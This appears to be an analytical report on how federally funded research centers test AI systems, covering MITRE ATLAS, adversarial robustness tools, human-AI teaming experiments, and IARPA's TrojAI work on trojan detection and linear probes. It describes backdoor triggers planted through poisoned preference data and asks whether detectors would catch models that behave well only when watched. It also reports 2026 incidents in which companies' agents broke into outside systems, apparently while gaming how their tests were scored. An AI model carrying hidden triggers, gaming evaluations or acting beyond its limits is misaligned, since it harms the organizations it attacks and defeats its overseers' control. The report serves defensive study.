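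The program office with the vehicle detector could use ATLAS as a checklist. The techniques Poison Training Data and AI Supply Chain Compromise would remind it of trojans, and Evade AI Model, that an enemy might paint a truck to fool the detector. For attacks, at least, ATLAS would also give the office, the vendor and the testers the common vocabulary that Kapusta and colleagues found missing.

Some mitigations are specific enough to act on. To protect its supply chain, an organization can run a deliberately altered model through its own process for acquiring and deploying models and see whether anyone catches it. This tests whether its procedures work in the situation for which IARPA designed TrojAI. In 2023, MITRE also released add-ons that let its attack simulator, Caldera, carry out ATLAS techniques, and Secure AI has since written scenarios for prompt injection against an organization's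 chatbot.

But the office would also want to know which attacks are likely and which defenses work, and it can't learn either from ATLAS. The catalog has no count of attempted attacks, so nobody can use it to calculate how often attackers try a technique or how often they succeed. For many of the links between mitigations and techniques, the catalog includes only a statement that a defense "can" prevent an attack.

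A few case studies include some evidence about defenses. In one, the altered logos on the phishing sites got past the model that detects imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the same system still flagged the sites. That supports using several different detectors, though it is only one example.

There is also little evidence that using ATLAS makes anyone safer. Microsoft calls it a "de facto Rosetta Stone" for security professionals, but Microsoft helped build it. Neither MITRE's overview nor Cunningham and Dotter report a comparison of teams that use the catalog with teams that don't. A basic experiment would take few resources. Two groups of analysts could plan the defense of the same system, with only one group given ATLAS, and researchers could count the attacks each group overlooks.

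### Harm without an attacker

ATLAS defines each of its 16 tactics by what "the adversary" is trying to do, so it excludes failures that no adversary caused, such as a hospital robot getting lost because of poor software or a language model developing a harmful aim in training. If someone had planted that aim through the training data, it would count as Poison Training Data, even if the model behaved identically.

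In 2026, AI companies' own agents tested this boundary. OpenAI concluded in an August 2026 technical report that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, in July. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The July 2026 data file has no case study of either incident, perhaps only because its newest entries date from July 31.

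ATLAS could describe much of what happened. To Hugging Face, the agents were intruders like any others, and ATLAS already has tactics for getting in, stealing passwords and moving through a network. MITRE would only have to list the agents as the attackers. But the resulting case study would start with the agents' first hostile step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their test was scored. No ATLAS tactic covers how an agent came to put that aim ahead of staying within its limits, which is what an alignment researcher would most want to know.

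Some of the mitigations would still help. Limits on an agent's running time, spending and tool use restrain it whether it is following a hacker's instructions or pursuing bad aims it learned in training. Filters that look for malicious instructions in incoming text work only in the first case, because aims learned in training don't appear in that text.

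## What other AI testing methods have the centers published?

MIT Lincoln Laboratory has published free software for testing how well AI models handle altered inputs, and experiments on whether people can work with and check AI systems. The Software Engineering Institute has a center for measuring trust in AI, and MITRE helped evaluate defenses against deceptive inputs. Unlike TrojAI, most of this work concerns weaknesses that nobody deliberately put in the models.

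### Testing with altered inputs

Testers can run more tests with the same set of pictures by altering them. Lincoln Laboratory's *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues, suggests three kinds of stress test. Targeted tests use changes that the system is likely to encounter in use, such as fog for a drone's camera. Broad tests use common disturbances such as noise and missing data. Adaptive tests search for any change that makes the system fail.

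They also suggest metamorphic testing, which can find faults even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a detector labels a truck military, then labels it civilian after the tester brightens the picture by 1 percent. One of the two labels must be wrong, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct label. This is useful for military testers, who are likely to have far more unlabeled pictures than labeled ones.

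An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. The tester sets a limit, usually written ε, on how much each pixel may change. A search then looks for the change δ that does the following:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

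Lincoln Laboratory's software for this is the rAI-toolbox, which Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, presented along with a tool for configuring experiments. It works with PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Welcome to the documentation for the responsible AI toolbox*, it treats the search for a perturbation as an ordinary PyTorch optimization problem, much like training a model. A typical test of this kind has five steps:

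1. The tester supplies a model, some labeled pictures and a value for ε.
2. The software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss.
3. It changes every pixel in the direction that increases the loss, and trims any change larger than ε.
4. It repeats this a set number of times and runs the model on the altered pictures.
5. The tester raises ε and starts again. The result is the model's accuracy at each value of ε.

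The search resembles trigger inversion, except that it can find a different change for every picture.

### A worked example

A hypothetical classifier sorts pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and labels the picture "vehicle" if the total is above a threshold. An attacker who raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by one level can move the total by up to 10,000 × 0.01, or 100.

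The tester has ten pictures. The classifier gets one wrong by 40 points and the other nine right by 60, 90, 150, 180, 250, 320, 380, 450 and 700 points. When ε is 1, the attacker can reverse the answers with margins of 60 and 90, which leaves seven correct.

| ε (brightness levels) | Largest possible shift | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
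| 1 | 100 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 400 | 20% | 90% |
| 8 | 800 | 0% | 90% |

The last column shows the effect of moving each pixel up or down by ε at random. The changes mostly cancel out, so the total typically moves by only about ε points, a hundredth of what an attacker can achieve. A tester who tried only random noise would conclude that the classifier was very robust.

No such simple formula exists for a real neural network, so the software has to search for the worst change and may miss it. The accuracy it reports is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the worst change. A model can look robust because the search was weak, so Kratkiewicz and colleagues recommend that testers share a standard set of attacks instead of each inventing their own. They mention AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and often gives a more reliable measure of a defense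 than the tests run by the researchers who proposed it.

A program office should also ask whether an enemy could make these changes. An attacker would probably need access to the signal between the camera and the model to alter every pixel by two levels. Someone who can only paint a truck would change fewer pixels, but by much more. The test is also a poor way to find trojans, because a trigger such as a yellow square on a stop sign changes pixels by far more than two levels. The accuracy curve is more useful for comparing two vendors' models than for predicting how often either will fail in the field.

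### The Pentagon's shared test tools

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, is the Pentagon's attempt to give its testers a common set of software. The department's AI office, the CDAO, runs it. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists 11 tools, of which companies developed nine and MIT two, including the rAI-toolbox. The companies' tools include one that finds pictures with probable labeling mistakes and another that turns test results into PowerPoint slides.

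Two of the tools, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Two Six Technologies' Armory, came out of GARD, a program on defending AI against deception. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the program, and MITRE helped evaluate the defenses.

MIT also contributed a library of common formats, now called MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering). In *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation*, Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues explain that many test tools already exist but are difficult to combine. Connecting each of ten tools to each of ten vendors' models could take 100 adapters if they all use different formats, but only 20 with a common format.

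A tester supplies four main things to MAITE. The table uses the invented vehicle detector from earlier.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Drone pictures, each with a correct label and metadata such as the altitude |
| Model | The vendor's detector |
| Augmentation | A program that darkens the pictures |
| Metric | The share of vehicles the detector finds |

The software loads the pictures in batches, applies the augmentation and runs the model. The metric scores the model's answers against the labels. The tester can repeat the run at several levels of darkness, then replace the vendor's detector with a competitor's without changing anything else.

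The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the company Kitware, makes realistic changes of this sort by modeling how a camera or other sensor behaves. NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* include an example with extreme lighting. Like the fog example, this kind of test involves no attacker. Its results depend on how accurately the software imitates bad conditions, which a tester can check only against real pictures taken in those conditions.

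Testers using the standard format still have to choose what to measure. CDAO warns its testers that their first metrics will not be the right ones for the system, and advises them to save some data because they will almost certainly divide it badly the first time. An office could follow the whole process correctly and still choose a metric that counts a missed tank and a missed bicycle equally.

JATIC also covers only one of CDAO's four kinds of testing. It tests the model, but not the larger system that contains it, the people using it, or the whole in realistic missions. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) set out a vision of tools for many kinds of model, but by 2024 the initial focus was image classification and object detection.

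Anyone can install MAITE, but in early 2024 CDAO offered access to the JATIC site only to people with military, government, FFRDC or UARC email addresses. CDAO's slides report widespread demand for shared tools but don't include the number of programs using them or an example of a test that changed a decision.

### Playing cards with an AI partner

Lincoln Laboratory has studied how people get along with AI partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to build five piles of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the partner's red cards. A good player has to work out why the partner gave a hint.

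*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 29 adults played Hanabi with two AI partners. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play learned the game through reinforcement learning, with a method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. After a practice game, each person played three games with each partner without knowing which was which.

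The researchers found no significant difference in score between the two partners, but people favored SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they trusted more and which they understood better. One participant scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet strongly preferred SmartBot.

The eighth question was which partner required more mental effort, and the answers were split. Some people found Other-Play easy because they had given up on working with it. An agency that asks analysts how tiring a system is could therefore conclude that a system is easy to use when analysts have stopped trying to work with it. An office might reject the better system if it relied on analysts' opinions, or buy one that analysts ignore if it measured only performance.

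Experienced players disliked Other-Play most. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. But 19 of the 29 participants counted as experts based on their self-ratings, so the overall preference might have been weaker in a more typical group. Any difference in how well the two partners played was not large enough to distinguish from the variation between games, but the sample is too small to show that they were equally good.

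### The 2025 follow-up

Later work has superseded the 2021 finding that people prefer rule-based partners. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested eight bots with 241 people, each of whom played four games with each of two bots. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to bots trained with off-belief learning, a newer method that discourages private conventions an outsider would not understand. People in the 2021 study were evidently reacting to the particular learned partner tested, rather than to learned partners in general.

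Lincoln Laboratory's own attempt to improve on Other-Play was less successful. Its researchers trained a bot, Any-Play, with partners that had different playing styles, hoping this would help it adapt to unfamiliar players. Any-Play averaged about 16 points with a varied pool of other AI bots, almost the best result in the experiment. But people gave it low ratings, so testing it with other bots was a poor substitute for testing it with people.

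The score that a person and a bot achieved together was also a weak predictor of how the person rated the bot. The correlation was 0.20 once the researchers excluded a bot that moved at random, so the score accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. Some measures of the bots' behavior, including how varied their actions were, predicted the ratings somewhat better, but none predicted them strongly.

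Obvious mistakes seemed to lower teamwork ratings. The researchers estimate that if the rate at which a bot discards cards it knows it could play rises by one percentage point, its teamwork rating falls by 9 points on a 35-point scale. That figure needs caution because it goes beyond the data. None of the seven non-random bots made this mistake more than about 0.5 percent of the time in games with other AI bots. The estimate also compares only seven bots, regardless of how many people rated them, and those bots differed in many other ways.

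Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable. Of the presses made after the AI played a card, 43 percent were for a card the AI should have known was unplayable, so people caught some real errors. This figure doesn't show what share of the errors they missed, which would be more useful to know for oversight.

Siu and colleagues hope that AI developers can use measures like these in training, as a stand-in for human opinion. That might produce partners that people accept more readily, but it could also teach a system to avoid good moves that look bad. The researchers mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that observers first took for a mistake and later recognized as the key to its victory. They suggest either training such moves out of a cooperative AI or explaining them to its partner beforehand. For an agency that cares about results, explaining them seems better,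 as long as the partner can check the explanation.

### Can people check a system's rules?

Some researchers propose expressing an autonomous system's behavior as precise logical rules, so that people can check it before the system acts. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could check behavior expressed in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time.

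The test used a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home without running into a red player. An invented rule shows the difficulty:

F[0,20](at flag) ∧ F[0,40](at home) ∧ G[0,40](more than one square from red)

F means "at some time" and G means "at all times", and the numbers give the period. The rule requires blue to be at the flag at some time in the first 20 steps, to be at home at some time in the first 40, and always to keep away from red. Blue can follow this rule without winning. It starts at home, so it satisfies the second condition before it moves, and it could then go to the flag and stay there.

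The researchers recruited 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, and gave each person 30 cases. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rule would win, whether no plan could follow it, or whether some plans that followed it would lose. They saw the rules as formulas, as English text or as decision trees.

The participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged about 33 percent. But half the rules in the full set were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have averaged about 50 percent.

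People usually recognized valid rules but mistook rules that allowed blue to lose for valid ones. The researchers suspect that many stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. This mistake is dangerous because an overseer who checks a system this way will approve too many bad rules.

People with experience in formal methods did better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An agency therefore couldn't solve the problem by accepting only the answers its experts felt sure about. English text and decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although people tended to prefer the text.

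The participants were new to the task, and only 13 had relevant experience, so the experiment provides little evidence of what trained inspectors could do. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer and faced no penalty for approving a rule that would fail. An officer responsible for a real robot might take more care. The rules of a real robot would also be much longer. The 45 percent figure is not an estimate of performance in the field, and Siu and colleagues don't present it as one.

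The researchers' review of earlier work is still a good reason for skepticism. They found 25 papers that claimed this kind of logic made systems easier for people to understand, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors. The researchers recommend showing people examples of what a system would do under a rule. An example of blue standing at the flag forever, for instance, would immediately expose the flaw in the invented rule. They also recommend asking people to choose among several rules and learning from how auditors train.

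### Calibrated trust

The Software Engineering Institute's Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) works on calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what a system can do. Analysts trust a detector too much if they accept nearly everything from an unreliable one, and too little if they recheck every answer from an excellent one. The Department of Defense (2025) lists calibrated trust among the areas testers should examine during development, to avoid costly changes later.

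One way to measure calibration is to compare how often people rely on a system with how often it is right. Suppose the vehicle detector is right on 95 percent of 800 clear pictures and 70 percent of 200 foggy ones, or 90 percent of all 1,000. If analysts accept 90 percent of its answers, their trust looks perfectly calibrated by this measure.

But the analysts may be accepting 90 percent in both kinds of weather, which is too little trust in clear air and far too much in fog. In their 2021 Hanabi paper, Siu and colleagues call this second problem one of trust resolution, meaning whether people's trust changes with the situation as the system's ability does. Separate figures for clear and foggy pictures aren't enough either, because if the analysts accept right and wrong answers equally often, they will let through about 90 of the detector's 100 mistakes. For each condition, a tester therefore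 needs to count how many correct answers people reject and how many mistakes they accept.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which is not presented as a center's work, develops questionnaire scales for how people perceive cooperation with AI. It uses three studies with 409 participants, including one in which 94 people played Hanabi. Such scales can show whether people feel that a system is a good partner, but that feeling can differ widely from performance, as it did for the participant who doubled his or her score with Other-Play and still preferred SmartBot.

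### Language models and agents

JATIC's main format suits an older kind of AI than the new commercial models the Pentagon is hurrying to use. According to JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)*, the library is for supervised machine learning, in which models learn from examples with correct answers. A picture of a truck has one correct label, but a summary of an intelligence report has many acceptable versions, and an agent can reach the right result through forbidden actions. A tester could write a metric that scores the agent's whole record of actions, but most of the work would be deciding what the metric should count.

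In 2024, CDAO said that generative AI had made it even more important to test people and AI together. Lincoln Laboratory's 2025 Hanabi paper tests them together, and its bots are agents in the sense that they choose their own moves. However, they are not language models, and the game lets them say almost nothing. A language model could explain a strange move, which might lead people to trust it whether or not they should.

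The other two centers have moved further toward language models, MITRE in ATLAS and the Software Engineering Institute in its trojan research. Both focus more on attackers than on the people who supervise a model.

A language model can also describe its plan in plain English, but people in the capture-the-flag experiment were no more accurate with the English version than with logical formulas. They could read the rule, but they still had to think of a plan that would satisfy it and lose the game.

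## Do the results reach civilian evaluators and alignment researchers?

Some of the results do. Anyone can download TrojAI's public models, read its final report and browse ATLAS. But there is little public evidence that alignment researchers use this work, and TrojAI's borrowing from alignment research is easier to document. In civilian government, MITRE runs two AI centers for NIST, and ten Energy Department laboratories belong to a task force that tests advanced models. There is no public record of a comparable role for APL, Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute.

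### How a result gets out

A center's work for a defense or intelligence sponsor usually has to pass a release review before anyone outside can see it. Reviewers look for classified information, vendors' secrets and details that would help an enemy. Approved work can be published as a paper, as code (APL's software for making trojaned models), as data (the models NIST posts) or as a shared reference such as ATLAS.

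Publication is not automatic, even for a program as open as TrojAI. As TrojAI was ending, SIGNAL Media reported that its final report "may or may not be publicly released". IARPA later released the report, which is dated January 23, 2026, about a year after the detector teams finished.

The Software Engineering Institute's sections of that report carry a Carnegie Mellon copyright notice with the usual terms. The Defense Department paid for the work under its contract with the university to run the institute, and the opinions are not an official government position. The government gets a license under a defense purchasing rule on technical data. Everyone else may copy and adapt the material for noncommercial purposes, with credit, under a Creative Commons license. The notice ends with the same number, DM 25-0204, on both sections that carry it, so the institute probably cleared them together.

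The noncommercial condition matters because much alignment research takes place at companies. But copyright covers the text and figures, not the method, so a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI could still build the same detector from the description. The company would need permission to put the text itself into a product.

Delay is probably the bigger problem. In one experiment, the institute tested the detectors that led a leaderboard on July 1, 2024. The results appeared in the January 2026 report, a year and a half later.

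Outsiders cannot count unreleased work. A university group that has published nothing on deceptive models has probably done little work on them, since academics need publications. A lack of publications from APL or Lincoln Laboratory is much weaker evidence of inactivity, because a sponsor may have paid for a great deal of work and withheld it.

### How much do outsiders use TrojAI?

Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told SIGNAL Media that the detector and evaluation teams had produced "a bit more than 150 publications". That figure includes papers by university researchers who built detectors and would have wanted to publish anyway. The final report lists roughly 70 authors, of whom about 25 work at the centers and more than 30 belong to the detector teams. The count may therefore reflect publishing at Purdue and Indiana University more than at APL, and it doesn't show who read the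 papers.

Reese gave one example of outside use. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, took no part in TrojAI, but he said its researchers used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for models trained by reinforcement learning and presented the work at Black Hat, a security conference. He also said the data seemed to have become a standard for research on poisoning attacks in AI safety. Reese runs the program, so he may overestimate its influence, and his one example is about protecting a model from attackers.

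Reese and colleagues are more modest in the final report, writing that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved", although they add that researchers around the world did use the data sets. This admission is more credible than the praise because it goes against their own interest.

They don't explain the shortfall, but the program's timing probably contributed to it. Alignment researchers mostly study language models, and TrojAI began serious work on these only after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023. The first language-model round came in April 2024, three months after Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. By then TrojAI had made thousands of traffic-sign classifiers and other small models of little interest to someone studying deception. Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents, the systems that alignment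 researchers worry about most, among the areas that the program left mostly or wholly unexplored.

Citations would be a better measure than the number of papers. Someone could count how many recent alignment papers on backdoors, hidden objectives and probes cite TrojAI, ATLAS or the centers' own research. But citations would be an imperfect measure of use, because a paper can cite TrojAI only as background, and a company can download the models and train a detector on them without publishing anything. Reese gave no citation or download counts, so the extent of outside use is unknown and may not be small.

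### What TrojAI borrowed from alignment research

The final report better documents what the evaluation team borrowed from other researchers than what they borrowed from the team. The table lists the alignment and interpretability work (interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model) that the team discussed or used in its study of language models and of triggers. It leaves out work the team cited only in passing.

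| Outside work | What the evaluation team did with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* | Summarized its findings | – |
| Poisoned Llama 2 model from an ETH Zurich competition | Measured which words influenced its answer | The trigger drew heavy attention |
| Sparse autoencoders | Searched for a feature that marks a trojan | Found none |
| Linear probes | Tried to recognize an active trojan from internal activity | Usually succeeded |
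| Competition on making triggers recognizable | Entered a tool | Second-highest average score |

The poisoned Llama 2 model is a good example of what outsiders can provide. Its makers attacked the step in which a language model learns from human preferences. In that step, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The makers reversed some of the choices in the data, which taught the reward model to favor harmful answers when a prompt ended in the made-up word "CalatheaOrnata". The language model then learned to give harmful answers to those prompts. For example, it refuses to help a user rob a bank, but agrees when the user adds the trigger word.

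Many of TrojAI's own language models got their trojans through more direct training, so this one let the team examine a different route. The evaluation team measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it produces the next one. The trigger received a large share, but the team looked at only one request, with and without the trigger. The comparison also favors long words, because the model processes "CalatheaOrnata" as seven separate pieces and the team added up the attention to all seven.

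A second test, on Google's Gemma 2 models, had a better control. The team compared a clean model with two trojaned ones, one that turned condescending in response to the word "thick" and one that did so in response to "seriously". Each trojaned model gave its own trigger more attention than the other two models did. But the test used only five prompts per trigger and, more importantly, relied on the team knowing which word to look at, which a buyer would not know.

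The Software Engineering Institute tried sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one idea, such as quantity or music. If a trojan has its own feature, the trigger should activate that feature.

The institute trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully". It then compared the features that were active with and without the trigger, dividing the number the two sets share by the number in at least one set. If features A, B, C and D are active without the trigger and B, C, D and E are active with it, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. A lower overlap in the trojaned model than in a clean one would suggest a trojan feature. The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower in a control comparison where neither set of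 inputs contained the trigger, so the trojan was not the cause.

The institute did better in a 2024 competition at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organizers put 16 trojans into an image classifier, then revealed 12 of the triggers and kept four secret. Competitors had to produce pictures of the triggers, and 100 people then tried to identify the trigger in each picture from eight choices.

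The institute's tool, FEUD, works in three stages:

1. It searches for a patch that makes the classifier give the wrong answer, as in ordinary trigger inversion.
2. A second model describes the patch in words.
3. An image generator redraws the patch, guided by the description.

For a patch that showed a clownfish, the tool's description correctly named the fish, and 92 percent of people recognized the picture. People averaged about 45 percent across the 12 known triggers, while guessing would score 12.5 percent. They averaged exactly 12.5 percent on the four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, and most of the other competitors also did badly on those.

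These results are modest, but they show real exchange with the research community. The institute worked on a problem that outsiders had set and let outsiders grade its answer, which is better evidence of contact than a shared vocabulary would be.

### Would a trojan detector find a deceptive model?

A language model that behaves well only when it seems to be observed resembles a trojaned one, because a hidden condition changes the behavior of both. A method that examines a model's internals should work whether an attacker planted that condition or it arose by accident in training. Reese and colleagues suggest that some of their methods can help find and fix AI safety flaws, because natural trojans arise without an attacker.

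The successful detectors depended on things that would be missing if a model acquired a hidden aim by accident. Weight analysis usually needs labeled models, and nobody can supply a set of language models known to be free of hidden aims. If a company's training process tends to produce such an aim, all of its models may have it, and comparing them with one another would show nothing unusual.

Trigger inversion works best on a small, consistent trigger, but the cue for a deceptive model might be any sign that nobody is checking, such as a missing log file or an access permission left open by mistake. Thousands of different inputs could serve as that cue. The searcher also has to recognize the bad behavior, which is easy if a model labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign and hard if an agent writes slightly worse code than it could.

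Another difference is that the official TrojAI rounds mostly used trojans that worked nearly every time, while a hidden aim that nobody planted might show itself one time in ten. The Software Engineering Institute's tests on models with less reliable trojans show how much this difference in reliability can matter.

The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05 on question-answering models, but some detectors did much worse on language models. Four of them scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test models, and the worst of these fell to roughly the level of guessing on 12 models with less reliable trojans. With only 12 models, the size of the drop is uncertain. These were also still planted trojans with fixed phrases and fixed responses, in models from the same source. A naturally deceptive model would differ from the official test models in more ways than these 12 did.

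#### Detection without examples

The best reply is that some detectors need few or no labeled models. Late in the program, most teams adapted their methods to work with very little data. Reese and colleagues single out a method that trains several smaller "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then runs a statistical test on the differences between the students and the original. If the original has a trojan, the students tend to differ from it in a characteristic way. The test uses the L1 norm of the differences, which is the sum of their absolute values.

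This is closer to what an alignment researcher needs, because it doesn't require knowing the trigger. It probably works because the students learn from ordinary inputs, which don't contain the trigger, so they never pick up the trojan. A hidden aim may be harder to remove this way. If the same reasoning produces both a model's useful work and its deception, a student that learns to do the work may also learn some of the deception. TrojAI didn't test this on a deceptive model.

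One theoretical concern from TrojAI is less serious for alignment. An attacker can use cryptography to hide a trojan, and Reese and colleagues consider such trojans especially difficult for detectors that have little data. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to hide a model's unintended aims in this way. Those aims might therefore be easier to find than the best trojan a skilled attacker could plant, though they could be harder to find than the trojans TrojAI tested.

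#### Probes

A linear probe takes a different approach. Instead of judging the whole model before purchase, it watches the model's internal activity for signs that the bad behavior is about to begin. The Software Engineering Institute built probes for trojaned language models as follows:

1. It ran a model on ordinary inputs and on inputs that contained the trigger.
2. It recorded the model's internal activity after each layer, as a list of numbers for the last piece of text.
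3. It labeled each recording as active if the input contained the trigger and the trojan's response appeared in the next 50 pieces of text.
4. For each layer, it subtracted the average inactive recording from the average active one.

The result is a direction *w*, and a new recording *h* gets the score *w* · *h*. Suppose each recording has only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) when the trojan is active and (1, 2) when it isn't. Then *w* is (2, −1). A new recording of (2.9, 1.2) scores 2 × 2.9 − 1.2 = 4.6, and one of (1.1, 1.8) scores 0.4. The two averages score 5 and 0, so a threshold halfway between them, at 2.5, would flag the first recording and pass the second.

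The institute tried this on 40 language models, some of which had several trojans. The probes' ROC-AUC, using the best layer for each trojan, had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates these figures, but only a little, because most of the probes performed about equally well in every layer after the fourth.

To check whether the probes were detecting only the trigger word, the institute repeated the experiment with ordinary inputs that ended in the last word of the trigger. Before the first layer, the probes then did no better than chance. By about the fourth layer, they worked as well as before, so they were detecting more than the final word.

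The timing of the response made a large difference. The institute measured an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 for trojans whose response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 for those whose response could come at any later point. Probes are evidently better at catching a model that is about to misbehave than one that will misbehave later, which is a problem for anyone monitoring an agent that might wait many steps for an opportunity.

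The labels in step 3 are the main limitation for the transfer argument. The institute could make them because it knew the trigger and the response. It also trained a separate probe for each trojan and tested it on new inputs with the same trojan. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a probe trained on one trojan can recognize another, let alone an aim nobody planted.

A better test would train a probe on several planted trojans and try it on different ones in the same model. If that worked, the next step would be to try the probe on a model that had learned to deceive without anyone planting the behavior. This is needed because planted trojans might all share some mark of how researchers plant them, and the probe might detect only that mark.

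Developers can sometimes get labels. A developer that catches its own agents attacking another company's computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, has records of the bad behavior. If it also kept the models' internal activity, or can reproduce it, it could train a probe to warn when the behavior recurs. The probe would be useful, but it would protect against a kind of failure that has already happened, in a model similar to the one that failed.

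The case for transfer is strongest for tools and experimental practices. TrojAI's controls and hidden test models would improve many alignment experiments, but the case for transferring its detectors is much weaker.

### Which centers work with civilian evaluators?

The federal government's main civilian evaluator of advanced AI is a small center at NIST. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

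NIST also worked with three of the centers on TrojAI, and that collaboration is the most direct way the centers' methods could reach CAISI. But working for the same agency doesn't prove that the two groups work together, and CAISI's documented partners are mostly other organizations.

The table gives the public record for the main federal efforts.

| Effort | Purpose | Centers with a named role |
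|---|---|---|
| TRAINS task force | Tests advanced models for national security risks | Sandia and nine other Energy Department laboratories |
| CAISI's company agreements | Give evaluators access to models before and after release | None, except through TRAINS |
| Executive Order 14409 | Sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities | None |
| NIST's two AI Economic Security Centers | Apply AI in manufacturing and protect critical infrastructure | MITRE |

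#### TRAINS and CAISI

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce began in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members jointly test models and develop new evaluation methods in fields such as nuclear security, biological weapons and cyberattacks. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

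The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten Energy Department laboratories among the taskforce's first members, including Sandia, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge. All ten are FFRDCs, so federally funded centers have some part in civilian AI evaluation.

Sandia is the only one of the ten that was also on TrojAI's evaluation team, but this is weak evidence of a link between the two efforts. The Energy Department's laboratories have long experience with nuclear weapons and other dangerous materials, and evaluators need that knowledge to judge whether a chatbot could help build a bomb. Sandia could have earned its place through that expertise alone, without its work on TrojAI.

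MITRE, APL, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute are not on the list, but they could still be involved. The list covers only the founding members. These include the Pentagon's AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), and either could bring in staff from a center without naming it.

CAISI has other ways to get help. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can see what the model can do. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified settings and let TRAINS members take part.

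CAISI partnered with a company, Scale AI, which developed DualChem, a new test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. Models often answered even after recognizing that the answer could be misused. A Scale executive said the company kept the data hidden because models learn widely distributed tests. TrojAI hid its test models for much the same reason.

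NIST is now using hidden data more widely. In July 2026, it launched AI Technology Evaluation, which *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described as a source of exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. That sounds similar to TrojAI's sequestered evaluation, but NIST was grading face-recognition software on hidden photographs long before TrojAI existed, so TrojAI may have taken the method from NIST.

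The work closest to alignment concerns agents. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines its operators' controls. Under these practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down the behavior and confirm containment before the agent resumes work. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST based them on established procedures for cybersecurity incidents and on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models. Executive Gov does not include ATLAS among the frameworks it names, and ATLAS does not currently cover incidents without a human attacker.

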